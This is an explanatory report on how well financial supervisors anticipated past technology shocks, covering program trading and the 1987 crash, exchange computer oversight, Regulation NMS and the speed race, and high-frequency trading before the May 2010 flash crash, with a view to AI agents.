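# How well financial supervisors anticipated past technology shocks, and what that suggests for AI

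## What financial supervisors do and how to judge their foresight

Financial supervisors are public bodies that oversee banks, markets and the firms that sell financial products. Some write rules, and others mainly inspect firms or watch for trouble. Most do a mixture, so this report uses "supervisor" for regulators too.

Since the 1980s, new technology has changed what financial supervisors oversee several times. Computers replaced trading floors. Traders then built programs that send and cancel very large numbers of orders at very high speed, which is now called high-frequency trading. Online platforms began to arrange loans outside bank branches, and crypto-assets grew into a market with its own exchanges and private substitutes for the dollar. The newest of these technologies is AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

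A new technology becomes a technology shock when it changes how finance works quickly enough to cause losses or disorder that existing rules did not prevent. The agencies that faced earlier shocks now have to decide what to do about AI, so it is useful to know how far they saw those shocks coming and what they did in time. It makes little sense to blame a supervisor for missing something it had no legal power to examine, or to praise one for a remark so general that any event would have confirmed it.

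### Who oversees what

Financial supervisors have roughly four jobs. They keep trading in securities (shares and bonds) and derivatives orderly, keep banks sound, protect customers, and protect financial stability, which is the ability of the whole system to keep working under stress. Countries assign these jobs differently. The United States spreads them over many agencies, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). Britain gives most of the work to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England. The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Bank sets out how they divide it.

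| Body | What it oversees | How it learns things | What it can make firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), US | Stock and bond markets, exchanges, brokers, investment funds | Registration, public filings, investigations | Disclose risks and follow conduct rules |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), US | Futures and most other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share index | Registration, reports from exchanges and dealers | Follow trading and reporting rules |
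| Federal Reserve, US | Companies that own banks, and some banks directly | Confidential examinations | Hold more capital, stop unsafe practices |
| Bank of England, UK | Banks, insurers and some large investment firms, plus the system as a whole | Supervision of firms, market contacts, stress tests | Hold more capital, limit some kinds of lending |
| FCA, UK | Conduct towards customers and in markets, trading venues, the soundness of firms the Bank does not cover | Authorisation, supervision, market monitoring | Follow conduct rules, or lose permission to operate |
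| Financial Stability Board (FSB), international | No firms; it coordinates national authorities | Its members | Nothing directly |

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 countries and four other financial centres. Its policies have no legal force, but members commit to adopting them at home. Under its charter, it also runs early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund and checks whether members have kept their commitments.

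In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does much of the customer-protection work that the FCA does in Britain. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, brings together the heads of the federal agencies, with the Treasury Secretary as chair, to look for dangers to the whole financial system. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte 2023), a survey written for Congress, explains that the council has less power than its name suggests, because in many cases it can only recommend a change to its members or to Congress.

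Financial supervisors have fairly similar powers. A supervisor usually starts with a licence or registration, which most financial activities need, and gets information through licence conditions such as reporting. It can then issue guidance on what worries it and what it expects of firms, and write rules that fill in the specifics where the legislature has set only a general goal. Finally, it can enforce, with fines, orders to stop, court cases or the loss of the licence. Enforcement is a poor tool for foresight because it takes time to prepare and goes case by case. Labonte points out that nothing stops a new product from reaching customers until somebody brings an action against it.

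Supervisors differ greatly in purpose. Bank supervisors try to prevent failures, because governments insure deposits and one bank's collapse can spread to others. They can read a bank's confidential books, order it to drop a line of business and, in extreme cases, seize the bank. The SEC works mostly by making companies disclose risks to investors, and it generally has no power to limit how much risk investors then take. So a heavy loss on a speculative share is not in itself an SEC failure. A disorderly market or a fraud comes much closer to being one.

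### The regulatory perimeter

Every supervisor has a regulatory perimeter, the legal line between the firms and activities it may oversee and those it may not. HM Treasury (2026), recording its yearly meeting with the FCA on the subject, says the perimeter determines which financial activities need the FCA's authorisation. Government and Parliament set the perimeter, and the FCA can only ask them to change it.

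New technology tends to appear at the edge of what supervisors regulate, known as the perimeter. In March 2026 the FCA published a list of 29 perimeter issues. One concerns people who ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with money. Those conversations are outside the perimeter, but a similar model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside it. The list also includes crypto-assets, which the FCA first raised publicly in June 2019. Six years and eight months later, in February 2026, the Treasury made legislation to regulate seven crypto activities.

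In the United States, oversight usually depends on a firm's legal status, so two firms doing much the same thing can answer to different agencies under different rules, and a product that resembles several older ones may have several possible supervisors or none that is sure it has authority.

The perimeter also limits what a supervisor can know. Firms that handle compensation claims in Northern Ireland are outside the FCA's remit, so the FCA says it has no data on how many there are. Claudia Biancotti of the Bank of Italy found the same problem on a larger scale after thieves took $1.46 billion in tokens from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit survived the rush of withdrawals, but it had no duty to report its finances, so outsiders could not judge whether it would stay sound.

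### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is organised work to spot and assess new developments before they cause harm. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), written for British civil servants, emphasises weak signals, which are small or surprising facts that look like noise until somebody connects them with others. The FCA has a research hub that does horizon scanning for emerging technology.

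Foresight differs from forecasting, which extends a past trend, usually to a number and a date. The Government Office for Science explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that forecasting breaks down over longer periods because the models assume the system will keep operating the same way, and the system changes. A technology shock is a change of this kind. For example, twenty years of records from a trading floor contain no information about what happens when the floor closes.

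It would be unfair to expect supervisors to predict when a shock will come or how large it will be. Biancotti thinks we can guess very little about when AI discoveries will come or what they will be. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) write in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* that the committee, the Bank of England body that monitors the whole financial system, cannot predict every risk and therefore tries to make the system resilient to whatever happens. That position is reasonable, but it could become an excuse. The way to tell is to check whether anyone identified how a shock could cause harm.

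The FCA's entry on deposit aggregators, websites that place a saver's money with various banks, is an example of a named mechanism. Deposits that reach a bank this way can be concentrated and could all be withdrawn at once, which would leave the bank short of cash. The entry gives no date or amount, but a bank supervisor could act on it immediately.

### The five questions and lead time

Five questions, the same for every case, make the cases comparable:

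1. Did supervisors notice the technology?
2. Did they name the way it could do harm?
3. Did they have data to watch it?
4. Did they act before the harm?
5. Did they act in a way that would have limited it?

Along with the answers, this report gives the lead time, which is the time between the first official warning that identifies how harm could occur and the harmful event. Merely mentioning the technology does not count as a warning, since supervisors mention a great many technologies.

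Suppose, for example, that a phone app lets customers automatically copy the trades of a few star investors. In March of year 1, the supervisor's newsletter notes that such apps are popular. In June of year 3, an official warns in a speech that if a star sells, thousands of copying accounts will sell in the same second, and shares in small companies will have no buyers. Many participants making the same trade at once is called herding. Brokers report their trades to the supervisor, but the reports don't show which trades are copies. In January of year 4, the supervisor requires the apps to show a risk warning at sign-up. In December of year 4, a star sells, the copying accounts follow, and a small company's shares lose a third of their value in ten minutes.

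The supervisor noticed the technology and named the harm, but it lacked the data to tell copied trades from others. It acted before the crash, but its warning would not have limited the damage, because customers who had read it would still have sold in the same second as everybody else. A rule that spread the copied orders over an hour might have helped. The lead time is eighteen months, measured from the speech to the crash. Counting from the newsletter would give forty-five months and overstate the supervisor's foresight.

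Whether eighteen months is enough depends on what the supervisor needs to do. It is ample time to issue a bulletin and probably enough to make a rule, but the crypto timetable suggests it is far too short if Parliament has to change the regulatory perimeter.

Each historical section that follows ends with its case answered against these five questions.

### Judging after the event

People who know how an event turned out tend to remember the outcome as having been obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it distorts any investigation of a financial failure. After a crash, the one memo that mentioned the danger stands out from the many others the same official received, but the official had no way of knowing at the time which one would matter. Relying on documents dated before the event, and looking at what else the same people were worried about, partly corrects for this. Official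 inquiries contain the best evidence, but they are also prone to hindsight bias because the people who wrote them knew the outcome.

A related mistake is to count only the warnings that came true. If one of the FCA's 29 perimeter issues becomes a scandal in 2029, people will probably cite it as proof of foresight and ignore the other 28. A fair test requires setting the list in advance and tracking every item on it, including the alarms that came to nothing. Histories of financial technology rarely do this, because people tend to write about the technologies that caused damage. A handful of famous cases can therefore show how foresight failed or succeeded, but not how often it succeeds.

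Vague warnings can also get credit as predictions, which is why question two is strict. "Innovation may create new risks" will be true whatever happens. A useful test is whether the warning could have turned out wrong, and whether a reader at the time could have used it to decide which firms to examine or which rule to write. The deposit-aggregator entry passes this test, but the newsletter in the invented example does not.

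### Warnings, rules and harms avoided

An agency can warn of a risk without making a rule about it, and can make a rule without preventing the harm. After the banking crisis, the Bank of England had a new duty to protect financial stability, but could pursue it only through public warnings and its powers to wind up failing banks. Mervyn King (2009), then the Bank's Governor, doubted that warnings would work on people who were making good money from the behaviour in question, and complained that the Bank could do no more than "issue sermons or organise burials".

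Parliament responded by creating the Financial Policy Committee. The committee can give the FCA and the Bank of England's own bank supervisors binding directions, or recommendations that they must either follow or publicly explain rejecting (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee*, last updated July 2026). In June 2014, for example, it recommended that lenders limit mortgages of 4.5 times income or more to 15% of new loans. The Bank's supervisors wrote rules to that effect and the FCA issued guidance.

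Many warnings never lead to legislation. In 2018 the competition authority recommended that the FCA oversee investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors. The FCA agreed and still does. In May 2025 the Government announced that it would not legislate, because it was giving other bills priority.

A rule can also miss, as in the copy-trading example. When a rule works, its effect may not be visible. Bennett and colleagues credit the Financial Policy Committee with helping the financial system through Britain's exit from the European Union without serious disruption, partly by publishing a running checklist of what governments and firms still had to arrange. They may well be right, but they are describing their own employer's work, the banks had their own reasons to prepare, and nobody can test how the exit would have gone without the checklist. The Government Office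 for Science concedes that foresight projects generally have the same problem, because it is hard to prove afterwards that they were the reason a bad idea was avoided.

Comparing countries that used a measure with countries that did not can sometimes help show whether it worked. When Covid-19 arrived, the committee cut to zero the extra capital it had been making banks hold, so that they could absorb losses and keep lending. Some countries did the same, while others had no such buffer to release. The Bank for International Settlements compared banks across these countries and found that lending grew more where supervisors had released the buffer. Evidence this good requires a group that went without the measure, which is rarely available when a rule covers a whole market at once.

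## The move to electronic trading, 1987 to 2005

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies' shares, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. American shares lost about $1 trillion in value between the previous Tuesday's close and that Monday's, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate the crash. People still traded shares face to face on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but computers already carried many of the orders there, and a few large investors had begun to sell by formula. The SEC and the CFTC, the futures supervisor, had been looking into those formulas for more than a year.

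### Program trading and portfolio insurance

A stock index future is a contract whose final value depends on an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large companies. Buying or selling one changes an investor's exposure to all 500 faster and more cheaply than trading the shares. Program trading means buying or selling a basket of shares at once. In 1987 people used the term loosely for two quite different strategies, index arbitrage and portfolio insurance.

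Index arbitrage profits from a gap between the price of the future and the price of the shares. David Ruder, then chairman of the SEC, gave an example in a 1987 speech, *The Impact of Derivative Index Trading on the Securities Markets*. The future trades at 318 and the matching basket of shares costs 315, so a trader sells the future and buys the shares. At expiry the two prices must be equal. If both end at 320, the trader loses two points on the future and gains five on the shares, making three points overall. Buying the shares and selling the future also pushes the two prices together. Computers found these gaps, but Ruder noted that they generally did not place the orders.

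Portfolio insurance lets a pension fund or similar investor limit its losses. The fund keeps its shares but sells futures when the market falls and buys them back when it rises. The futures it has sold gain value as prices drop, which offsets part of the loss on the shares. This works well for one fund, but in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the task force's staff recalls that funds were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way when the crash came.

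When many funds follow the same rule, their selling can trigger more selling, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index stands at 300, insured funds together sell $1 billion of futures for every 3 points it loses, and the futures price must fall 1.5 points to attract buyers for each $1 billion sold. Bad economic news takes the index down 12 points to 288, so the funds sell $4 billion of futures and the futures price falls to 282. Arbitrageurs then buy futures and sell shares, which are still at 288, until shares also reach 282. The index has now lost another 6 points, so the funds sell again.

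| Round | Points just lost | Futures the funds sell | Level that futures, then shares, reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $4 billion | 282 |
| 2 | 6 | $2 billion | 279 |
| 3 | 3 | $1 billion | 277.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | $0.5 billion | 276.75 |

Each round of falls is half the size of the one before, so the index settles at about 276. News that justified a 12-point fall has led to a 24-point fall. In general, the total fall is the first fall divided by 1 − r, where r is the size of each round relative to the previous one. The value of r depends on the buyers. If they grow nervous and want a drop of 2.4 points for each $1 billion of stock they buy, r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the index ends at 240. If they want 3 points, r is 1 and the formula gives no limit to the fall. Economists call this the cascade theory, and the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) described it as perhaps the most widely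 held explanation of the crash.

### What officials said before the crash

Ruder publicly described this cascade on 6 October 1987, thirteen days before it seemed to happen. In his scenario, bad news pushes futures below the price of shares, arbitrageurs sell shares, and the lower share prices make portfolio insurers sell more futures, which restarts the cycle. He attributed the worry to "some commentators", but his footnote cites a page of a March 1987 report by the SEC's own staff. He said the SEC was considering responses, and the first he described was halting trading in shares and derivatives together for 30 minutes to an hour, to calm people and give buyers time to appear.

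Two earlier falls in the Dow prompted the staff report. The index lost 120 points over 11 and 12 September 1986, and 115 points in little more than an hour on 23 January 1987. The staff concluded that economic news had caused the September fall and that index trading had only speeded it up. They could find no single main cause for the January fall.

John Dingell, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the SEC, wrote to the agency on 27 January 1987 that program trading was destabilising the markets and that the SEC should stop hiding behind studies. In the passages that survive in SEC speeches, he did not explain how a collapse would happen. Charles Cox, an SEC commissioner, answered him in a February speech, *The Uncertain Future of Market Confidence* (1987). Cox called market volatility a "myth" and pointed out that the twenty largest one-day percentage moves in the Dow had all happened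 more than fifty years earlier. He thought a collapse driven by programs unlikely, because traders would learn that they could make money by buying into a sharp fall.

Cox was right that arbitrage stops once futures and share prices are level. But portfolio insurance can reopen a gap between them, and he mentioned it only in passing, in a section about small investors. His fifty years of price records came almost entirely from a market without index futures, so they provided little evidence of how index futures might affect it.

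Before the crash, supervisors dealt competently with a smaller problem that recurred on known dates. Four times a year, index futures and options expired together, and the last hour of trading became very volatile because arbitrageurs all closed their positions at once. In September 1986 the SEC asked the New York exchange to collect index-related orders half an hour before the close on those days and publish any imbalance, so that buyers or sellers could come forward. In 1987 the New York and Chicago exchanges moved the settlement of some contracts to the morning. Ruder reported much calmer expiry days afterwards.

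Ruder admitted that data was a weakness. Reconstructing who traded what in September 1986 and January 1987 had taken weeks, because no one kept complete, easily accessible records of index-related trading. The SEC was still working with the exchanges on a routine way to record these trades.

### What the Brady commission found

The task force, usually called the Brady commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, had sixty days and reported in January 1988. It blamed the first fall on a large trade deficit, which raised interest rates, and on a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. Portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then sold without regard to price. Other traders anticipated these sales and sold first, which lowered prices and led the insurers to sell more.

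Very few institutions did much of the selling. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Only 3% of all publicly traded shares changed hands in the four trading days of the fall. The insurers had assumed they would always find buyers, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity" (liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price).

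It also concluded that shares, share futures and share options were one market but were overseen as several. Arbitrageurs used the New York exchange's order-routing computer to link New York with Chicago, but it was no longer useful to them after midday on the 19th, and the link between the two markets broke. Prices kept falling after that, which the simplest version of the cascade does not easily explain.

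Other investigators doubted the cascade. The CFTC (1988) found no evidence that index arbitrage and portfolio insurance together had caused the crash or a downward spiral, and its final report described the cascade as at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices. The data in *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* support this view for arbitrage, which made up about 9% of New York volume on 19 October, but portfolio insurers accounted for between 12% and 24% of the selling in S&P 500 futures. Ruder (1988) told Congress in March that SEC staff held no single factor responsible.

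The CFTC had an interest in clearing the futures markets it oversaw of blame, but its argument deserves weight. Portfolio insurance probably didn't start the fall and may not have produced the neat loop in the example. But it seems very likely to have deepened the fall, because it led to billions of dollars of selling that ignored price and that other traders could predict.

The task force made five recommendations:

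- one agency to coordinate the issues that cut across markets, with the Federal Reserve as the likeliest candidate
- a unified system for settling trades
- consistent margins, the deposits that traders put down
- circuit breakers, meaning price limits and coordinated trading halts
- information systems to watch related markets together

Congress did not put one agency in charge. Wendy Gramm, the new chairman of the CFTC, told the Senate in March 1988 that her agency needed no change in its legal authority (Gramm 1988). The government settled for a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

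In October 1988 the New York exchange adopted circuit breakers that would stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. The Chicago futures exchange used price limits, which forbid trades below a certain price for a set time. The thresholds were deliberately wide. Gould (1988), a Treasury official, had warned Congress in June that narrow limits that kept shutting the market would be self-defeating.

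The first real test of the circuit breakers came on 13 October 1989. Futures hit their 30-point limit and the Dow closed down 191 points, according to the GAO's *Assessment of SEC and CFTC Studies* (1990). The Dow lost another 63 points on Monday morning before recovering to close up 88. The recovery is encouraging, but the Dow had not fallen far enough to halt trading in shares, so the main breaker remained untested.

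### Who could inspect the computers

After 1987 supervisors also had to worry about whether exchange computers could cope with a panic, and whether anyone in government could tell if they would. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these questions in four reports. *Futures Market* (1989) covered the Chicago exchanges, and *Financial Markets* (1990) covered the systems that settle trades. A second report called *Financial Markets* (1991) covered trading systems more generally, and *Global Financial Markets* (1991) covered international markets.

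| Review | What the GAO examined | What it recommended | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, September 1989 | The Chicago exchanges' planned computer systems, and whether they would expose cheating by floor traders | Nothing listed; it told Congress that the CFTC lacked the technical resources to assess the systems | No reply recorded |
| GAO, July 1990 | Oversight of the computers that clear and settle trades | Build the ability to assess them; make clearing houses review their own risks; fix known weaknesses | The SEC hired one expert and told clearing houses to report yearly. The CFTC got one clearing house to correct several faults, but set no new standards |
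| GAO, April 1991 | Oversight of automated trading and settlement | Hire technical experts quickly; give Congress a timetable | The SEC decided to enlarge its technical staff. The CFTC advertised a post and filled nothing. Neither produced a timetable |
| GAO, September 1991 | Automation in markets that trade across borders | Work out common principles through international bodies | Both agreed to go on talking. The CFTC feared that specific standards would stifle innovation |

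The GAO marked every recommendation in the table "Closed – Implemented", including those for timetables that neither agency wrote, so the labels made the agencies look more compliant than they were. The CFTC's task force on the subject had not met for a year, and the CFTC questioned whether it needed one. The SEC took the matter more seriously, but in 1991 the GAO still thought that the SEC's single new expert was not enough.

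The SEC responded to the same problem with its Automation Review Policy. In *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989), it asked exchanges and similar bodies to assess, "on a voluntary basis", how much trading their systems could handle and how easily those systems might fail. A second statement followed in 1991, and together the two covered independent reviews, yearly reports on systems and notice of outages.

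The policy named sensible things to check and gave the SEC a flow of information it had lacked, but it could not compel anyone to act. The SEC's inspector general, which audited the programme in 1997 and 1998, pointed out that the policy statements were not rules and relied on cooperation. In 2001 the GAO reported in *Information Systems* that capacity problems and other disruptions at the exchanges had recently delayed trading information across the national market. The policy stayed voluntary for exchanges until the SEC replaced it with the binding Regulation SCI, which it proposed in 2013.

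### New venues, 1994 to 2000

In the early 1990s computers made it cheap to set up a private trading system, where large investors could deal with each other away from an exchange. Trading in one company's shares could then split among several places, known as fragmentation. Investors might miss the best price because it was displayed elsewhere, but competition might lower costs for everybody. In 1993 the GAO told Congress that there was not enough data to settle the question and urged the SEC to plan how it would monitor the effects.

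The SEC's Market 2000 study, begun in 1992 and published in January 1994, was the closest the agency came to horizon scanning in these years. The staff judged the markets generally healthy, according to *Markets Advised to Fine-Tune* (1994), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. They relied on competition among venues to get investors the best deal. WatersTechnology's *Market 2000 Study Boosts Off-Exchange Trading Systems, But Suggests Some Rethinking* adds that they endorsed private trading systems but wanted them to keep records and report their trading.

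Within weeks the SEC proposed such a rule, in *Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements for Trading Systems Operated by Brokers and Dealers* (1994). The staff had foreseen that private trading systems would matter, and they asked for data before anything had gone wrong. This is the most useful step from the period for later supervisors to copy.

Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in December 1998, dealt with the legal status of these "alternative trading systems". A system that matched buyers and sellers looked like an exchange, but its owner was usually registered as a broker. The SEC let owners either register as an exchange or stay a broker and accept extra duties that grew with the system's size. A system with at least 5% of the trading in a share had to put its best prices into the public quotations. The largest systems also had to meet capacity and security standards drawn from the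 SEC's automation policy.

Regulation ATS put large new trading systems under binding rules for their computers while the established exchanges were still under voluntary ones. The SEC had foreseen that a private system might grow so important that its failure would disrupt the wider market, and that most investors would not see its prices. It extended its regulation in good time, and could do so without a new law because Congress had left it enough discretion.

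Futures and other derivatives had a similar problem. The GAO's *Commodity Exchange Act* (2000) examined electronic trading both on futures exchanges and in private deals between dealers and large customers, where the law was less clear. It observed that setting rules for market risk is hard in calm periods and harder when technology is changing quickly, and recommended that the agencies monitor the technology and report any concerns to Congress.

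The agencies agreed in August 2000. That December Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which based the rules for a trading venue on what it traded and how expert its users were. The GAO expected this to end the unequal treatment it had found of electronic systems. It had also asked the CFTC to follow the industry's work on safe practice for automated order routing, and the CFTC approved industry guidelines in June 2002. This time the agencies largely did what the GAO asked, but it had mostly asked them to watch and report, and it did not say what danger to watch for.

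### Regulation NMS and the reward for speed

By 2004 Nasdaq was fully automated, while the New York Stock Exchange still relied on its trading floor. An old rule required traders to respect better prices on other exchanges, even if a person there took many seconds to respond. In 2005 the SEC voted three to two to replace it with Regulation NMS (for "national market system"), according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Issues Regulation NMS Adopting Release*.

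The central part of Regulation NMS is Rule 611, the trade-through rule. Suppose exchange A offers a share at $10.02 while exchange B displays an offer at $10.01. A buyer who pays $10.02 on A has "traded through" the better price on B. Rule 611 requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent this. The SEC's economists had estimated that about one trade in 40 was a trade-through, and the majority of commissioners wanted investors who displayed good prices to be sure of a trade.

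The rule rewarded speed. It protected only automated quotations, which a computer would execute immediately, so brokers could ignore the prices of an exchange that answered by hand. The SEC also ruled out any deliberate delay and asked for "the fastest response possible". The protection also made it easier for new exchanges to enter the market, because brokers had to send orders to whichever venue displayed the best price.

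With several venues linked like this, a tiny head start is worth money. Suppose the price of a share jumps from $10.00 to $10.05 on exchange A, while B still shows an old offer at $10.01. The first trader to reach B buys at $10.01, sells on A at $10.05 and makes four cents, while the second makes nothing. The owner of the old offer needs to cancel it before either of them arrives. A lead of a millionth of a second is as good as a lead of a full second, so all three have a reason to buy faster equipment.

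Rule 611 was not the only cause of this. The same race can start wherever a share trades on more than one electronic venue, and Nasdaq's venues had linked themselves privately without such a rule. Regulation NMS extended the arrangement to the whole market and gave it legal force.

The SEC expected and wanted faster trading. Its 2005 release on Regulation NMS named "much greater speed of execution" as a primary effect of the rule, but the agency was comparing execution in one second with execution in fifteen. The shortest interval suggested in public comments was 250 milliseconds. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) acknowledged that neither the agency nor the commenters had contemplated strategies that trade in microseconds, or millionths of a second. The SEC was then deciding whether the exchange IEX could slow incoming orders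 by 350 microseconds, about 1/700 of 250 milliseconds. The agency had a reason to stress how much had changed, because it was relaxing its own ban on delays, but regulators rarely admit so plainly that they missed something.

The two commissioners who voted against the rule, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, did not warn of a speed race either, or at least did not make it their main objection. In their *Dissent* (2005), they argued that the rule would damage competition and innovation to solve a problem that hardly existed. They put the cost of trade-throughs in 2003 at $321 million at most, less than a hundredth of one percent of the value traded. They also feared "unforeseen consequences", which is too vague to count as a warning.

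Their best idea was for the SEC to introduce the rule in stages and measure its effects before going further. That would have given someone a reason to look at what traders were doing between stages, even without knowing what to look for.

After the crash of May 2010, people blamed high-speed trading, among other causes, as the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* recounts. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, and Atkins, by then its chairman, called the rule "a grave misstep" (Atkins 2026). The number of exchanges trading these shares has grown from about eight in 2005 to 17, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), and the SEC blames the rule for guaranteeing business to each new one. Commissioner Peirce supported repeal in *Disorder Protection Rule* (2026) but asked the staff whether repeal might lead to still more venues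 and complexity, as one commenter had predicted. Repeal was still a proposal in September 2026 (Basar 2026).

### The five questions

The period contains three different harms, and supervisors did not foresee them equally well.

| Question | Crash of October 1987 | Failures of exchange computers | Race for speed after 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes, by 1986 | Yes, by 1989 | They noticed automation, but not trading in microseconds |
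| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Yes, in March 1987 | Yes: too little capacity, weak security | No |
| Did they have data to watch it? | Very little; three days' trading took weeks to reconstruct | Some, from voluntary reports | They had counts of missed prices, which would not reveal a race |
| Did they act before the harm? | Only on expiry days | Yes, with a voluntary policy | No; their own rule encouraged speed |
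| Would the action have limited it? | No | Partly | No |
| Lead time | About seven months | Several years, though the failures have no single date | None by 2005 |

Supervisors had at most seven months' warning of the 1987 crash, counting from a staff report that described the scenario on one page and whose main finding was reassuring. Counting from Ruder's speech, they had thirteen days. Even seven months was probably too short to put his remedy in place. The New York exchange could already halt its own floor, but futures trading would have continued in Chicago, under a different agency. After the crash, agreeing on circuit breakers took about a year, even with Congress and the White House pressing for action.

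## High-frequency trading and the flash crash of May 2010

By the end of 2009 computers did most of the trading in American shares. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, its execution time for small orders fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, the number of daily trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The SEC (2010) published these figures in January 2010, when it asked the public whether the change had helped or hurt long-term investors. Less than four months later, on 6 May, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Traders called it the flash crash, a name now used for any very fast fall that reverses within minutes.

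### How high-frequency traders earn money

Much high-frequency trading (HFT) is market making, which means offering to buy and sell all day and earning the difference between the two prices. If a firm buys a share at its bid of $20.00 and sells it at its offer of $20.01, it makes one cent. Many exchanges also pay a rebate to whoever posted the waiting order, funded by a fee on whoever trades against that order. SEC rules cap the fee at 0.3 cents a share. With a rebate of 0.25 cents a share on both the purchase and the sale, the firm makes 1.5 cents.

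The risk comes between the two trades. If the firm buys at $20.00 and the price drops to $19.95 before it can sell, it loses about 5 cents, more than it makes on three good round trips. So it watches related prices and cancels its bid as soon as they start to fall. According to the SEC, firms like this can cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second of sending them.

Other HFT firms practise arbitrage. Index arbitrage survived from the 1980s and gained another instrument, the exchange-traded fund, which trades like a single share but tracks a whole basket. When the prices of the fund and the basket diverge, a firm buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Firms do the same with one share on two exchanges, and they also trade against quotes that slower traders have not yet updated.

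The SEC was more worried about two other strategies. One was order anticipation, in which a firm detects that a large investor is buying, buys first and then sells to that investor at a higher price. The other was momentum ignition, in which a firm tries to start a price move itself, for example by sending and cancelling many orders to "spoof" other traders' programs into following.

All these strategies depend on being faster than somebody else. Exchanges therefore rent out space beside their matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, in a service called co-location. Light in a cable covers about 200 metres in a microsecond. Nasdaq took an average of 294 microseconds to handle an order in late 2009, so for a firm thirty kilometres away, the signal's round trip would take about as long as the handling. Firms can also buy data directly from each exchange and receive it before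 the public feed, which combines data from all the exchanges.

Some of this activity lay outside the regulatory perimeter. Exchanges need SEC approval to sell co-location, but independent data centres that rent out the same kind of space do not. Not every HFT firm was a registered broker, and in 2010 the SEC was still asking whether all of them should have to register.

The SEC put HFT's share of American share trading at typically "50% of total volume or higher". It took the estimate from the press, citing a Reuters article that gave 60% and a Wall Street Journal article that gave more than half. Although the SEC oversaw the market, it had no count of its own, partly because nobody had agreed on a definition of HFT. It listed common features, such as very fast programs, brief holding periods and ending the day with almost no position, but declined to settle on a precise definition because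 a single firm might run several strategies, some useful and some harmful.

### What the SEC asked in January 2010

The January document was a concept release, which an agency uses to collect opinions before deciding whether to propose rules. The SEC said it had reached no conclusions and asked well over a hundred questions. Many concerned fairness, such as whether investors who trade in seconds could compete with firms that trade in microseconds, and whether hidden trading was making public prices worse.

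A few of the SEC's questions came very close to what happened in May. It asked whether the orders of HFT market makers were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed", and for any evidence that these firms supplied more or less liquidity in times of stress. It also explained why they might supply less. In return for their privileges, specialists on the old trading floor had to keep quoting prices and avoid destabilizing the market. HFT firms had largely replaced them without taking on those duties. Most HFT firms also had no customers, so nobody was in a position to press them to keep trading when markets were under stress.

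Two paragraphs dealt with danger to the market as a whole. The SEC suggested that many firms might be running similar strategies, and that if those strategies lost money at the same time, prices could swing widely and the losses could spread to the firms' lenders. As reassurance, it noted that the share markets had kept working in autumn 2008, when trading volume and volatility hit records, and that investors could generally trade at the prices on display. This was better evidence than Commissioner Cox's price records in 1987, because HFT firms were already active in 2008. But prices that autumn fell over days and weeks, which gave people time to decide whether to buy.

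The SEC also raised possible remedies. It asked whether orders should have to stay open for a minimum time, such as one second, whether exchanges could process all orders in one batch each second, and whether firms that paid for co-location should have to keep quoting.

It is hard to say whether the SEC's question counts as a warning, but it seems fair to call it a weak one. It was one of a great many questions and made no prediction that could turn out to be wrong. However, it described a way for harm to occur, and an examiner who read it would have known which firms to visit and what to ask them. The warning was also incomplete, because the SEC's examples of arbitrage involved shares and exchange-traded funds, and the SEC did not ask what would happen if a shock arrived from the futures market, which the CFTC oversaw.

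The SEC acknowledged how little it could measure and asked the public which data would be most useful for judging HFT firms' liquidity. The reports that trading venues had to publish gave speeds only to a tenth of a second and left out how long cancelled orders had been on display, so they contained almost nothing about the behaviour in question. Measuring what large investors paid to trade usually required private data.

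### Pending rules and two separate agencies

By the time of the crash, the SEC had four relevant proposals open. The first three appear in the concept release, and the SEC added the fourth on 14 April.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | Bearing on 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash orders | September 2009 | Stop venues from showing an order to selected traders for a fraction of a second before others can see it | None |
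| Dark pools, which are private venues that hide their orders | November 2009 | Make them display more of their orders | None |
| Market access | January 2010 | Make brokers apply risk controls to customers who send orders straight to an exchange | Little, because the sale at the centre of the crash was deliberate and took place in futures |
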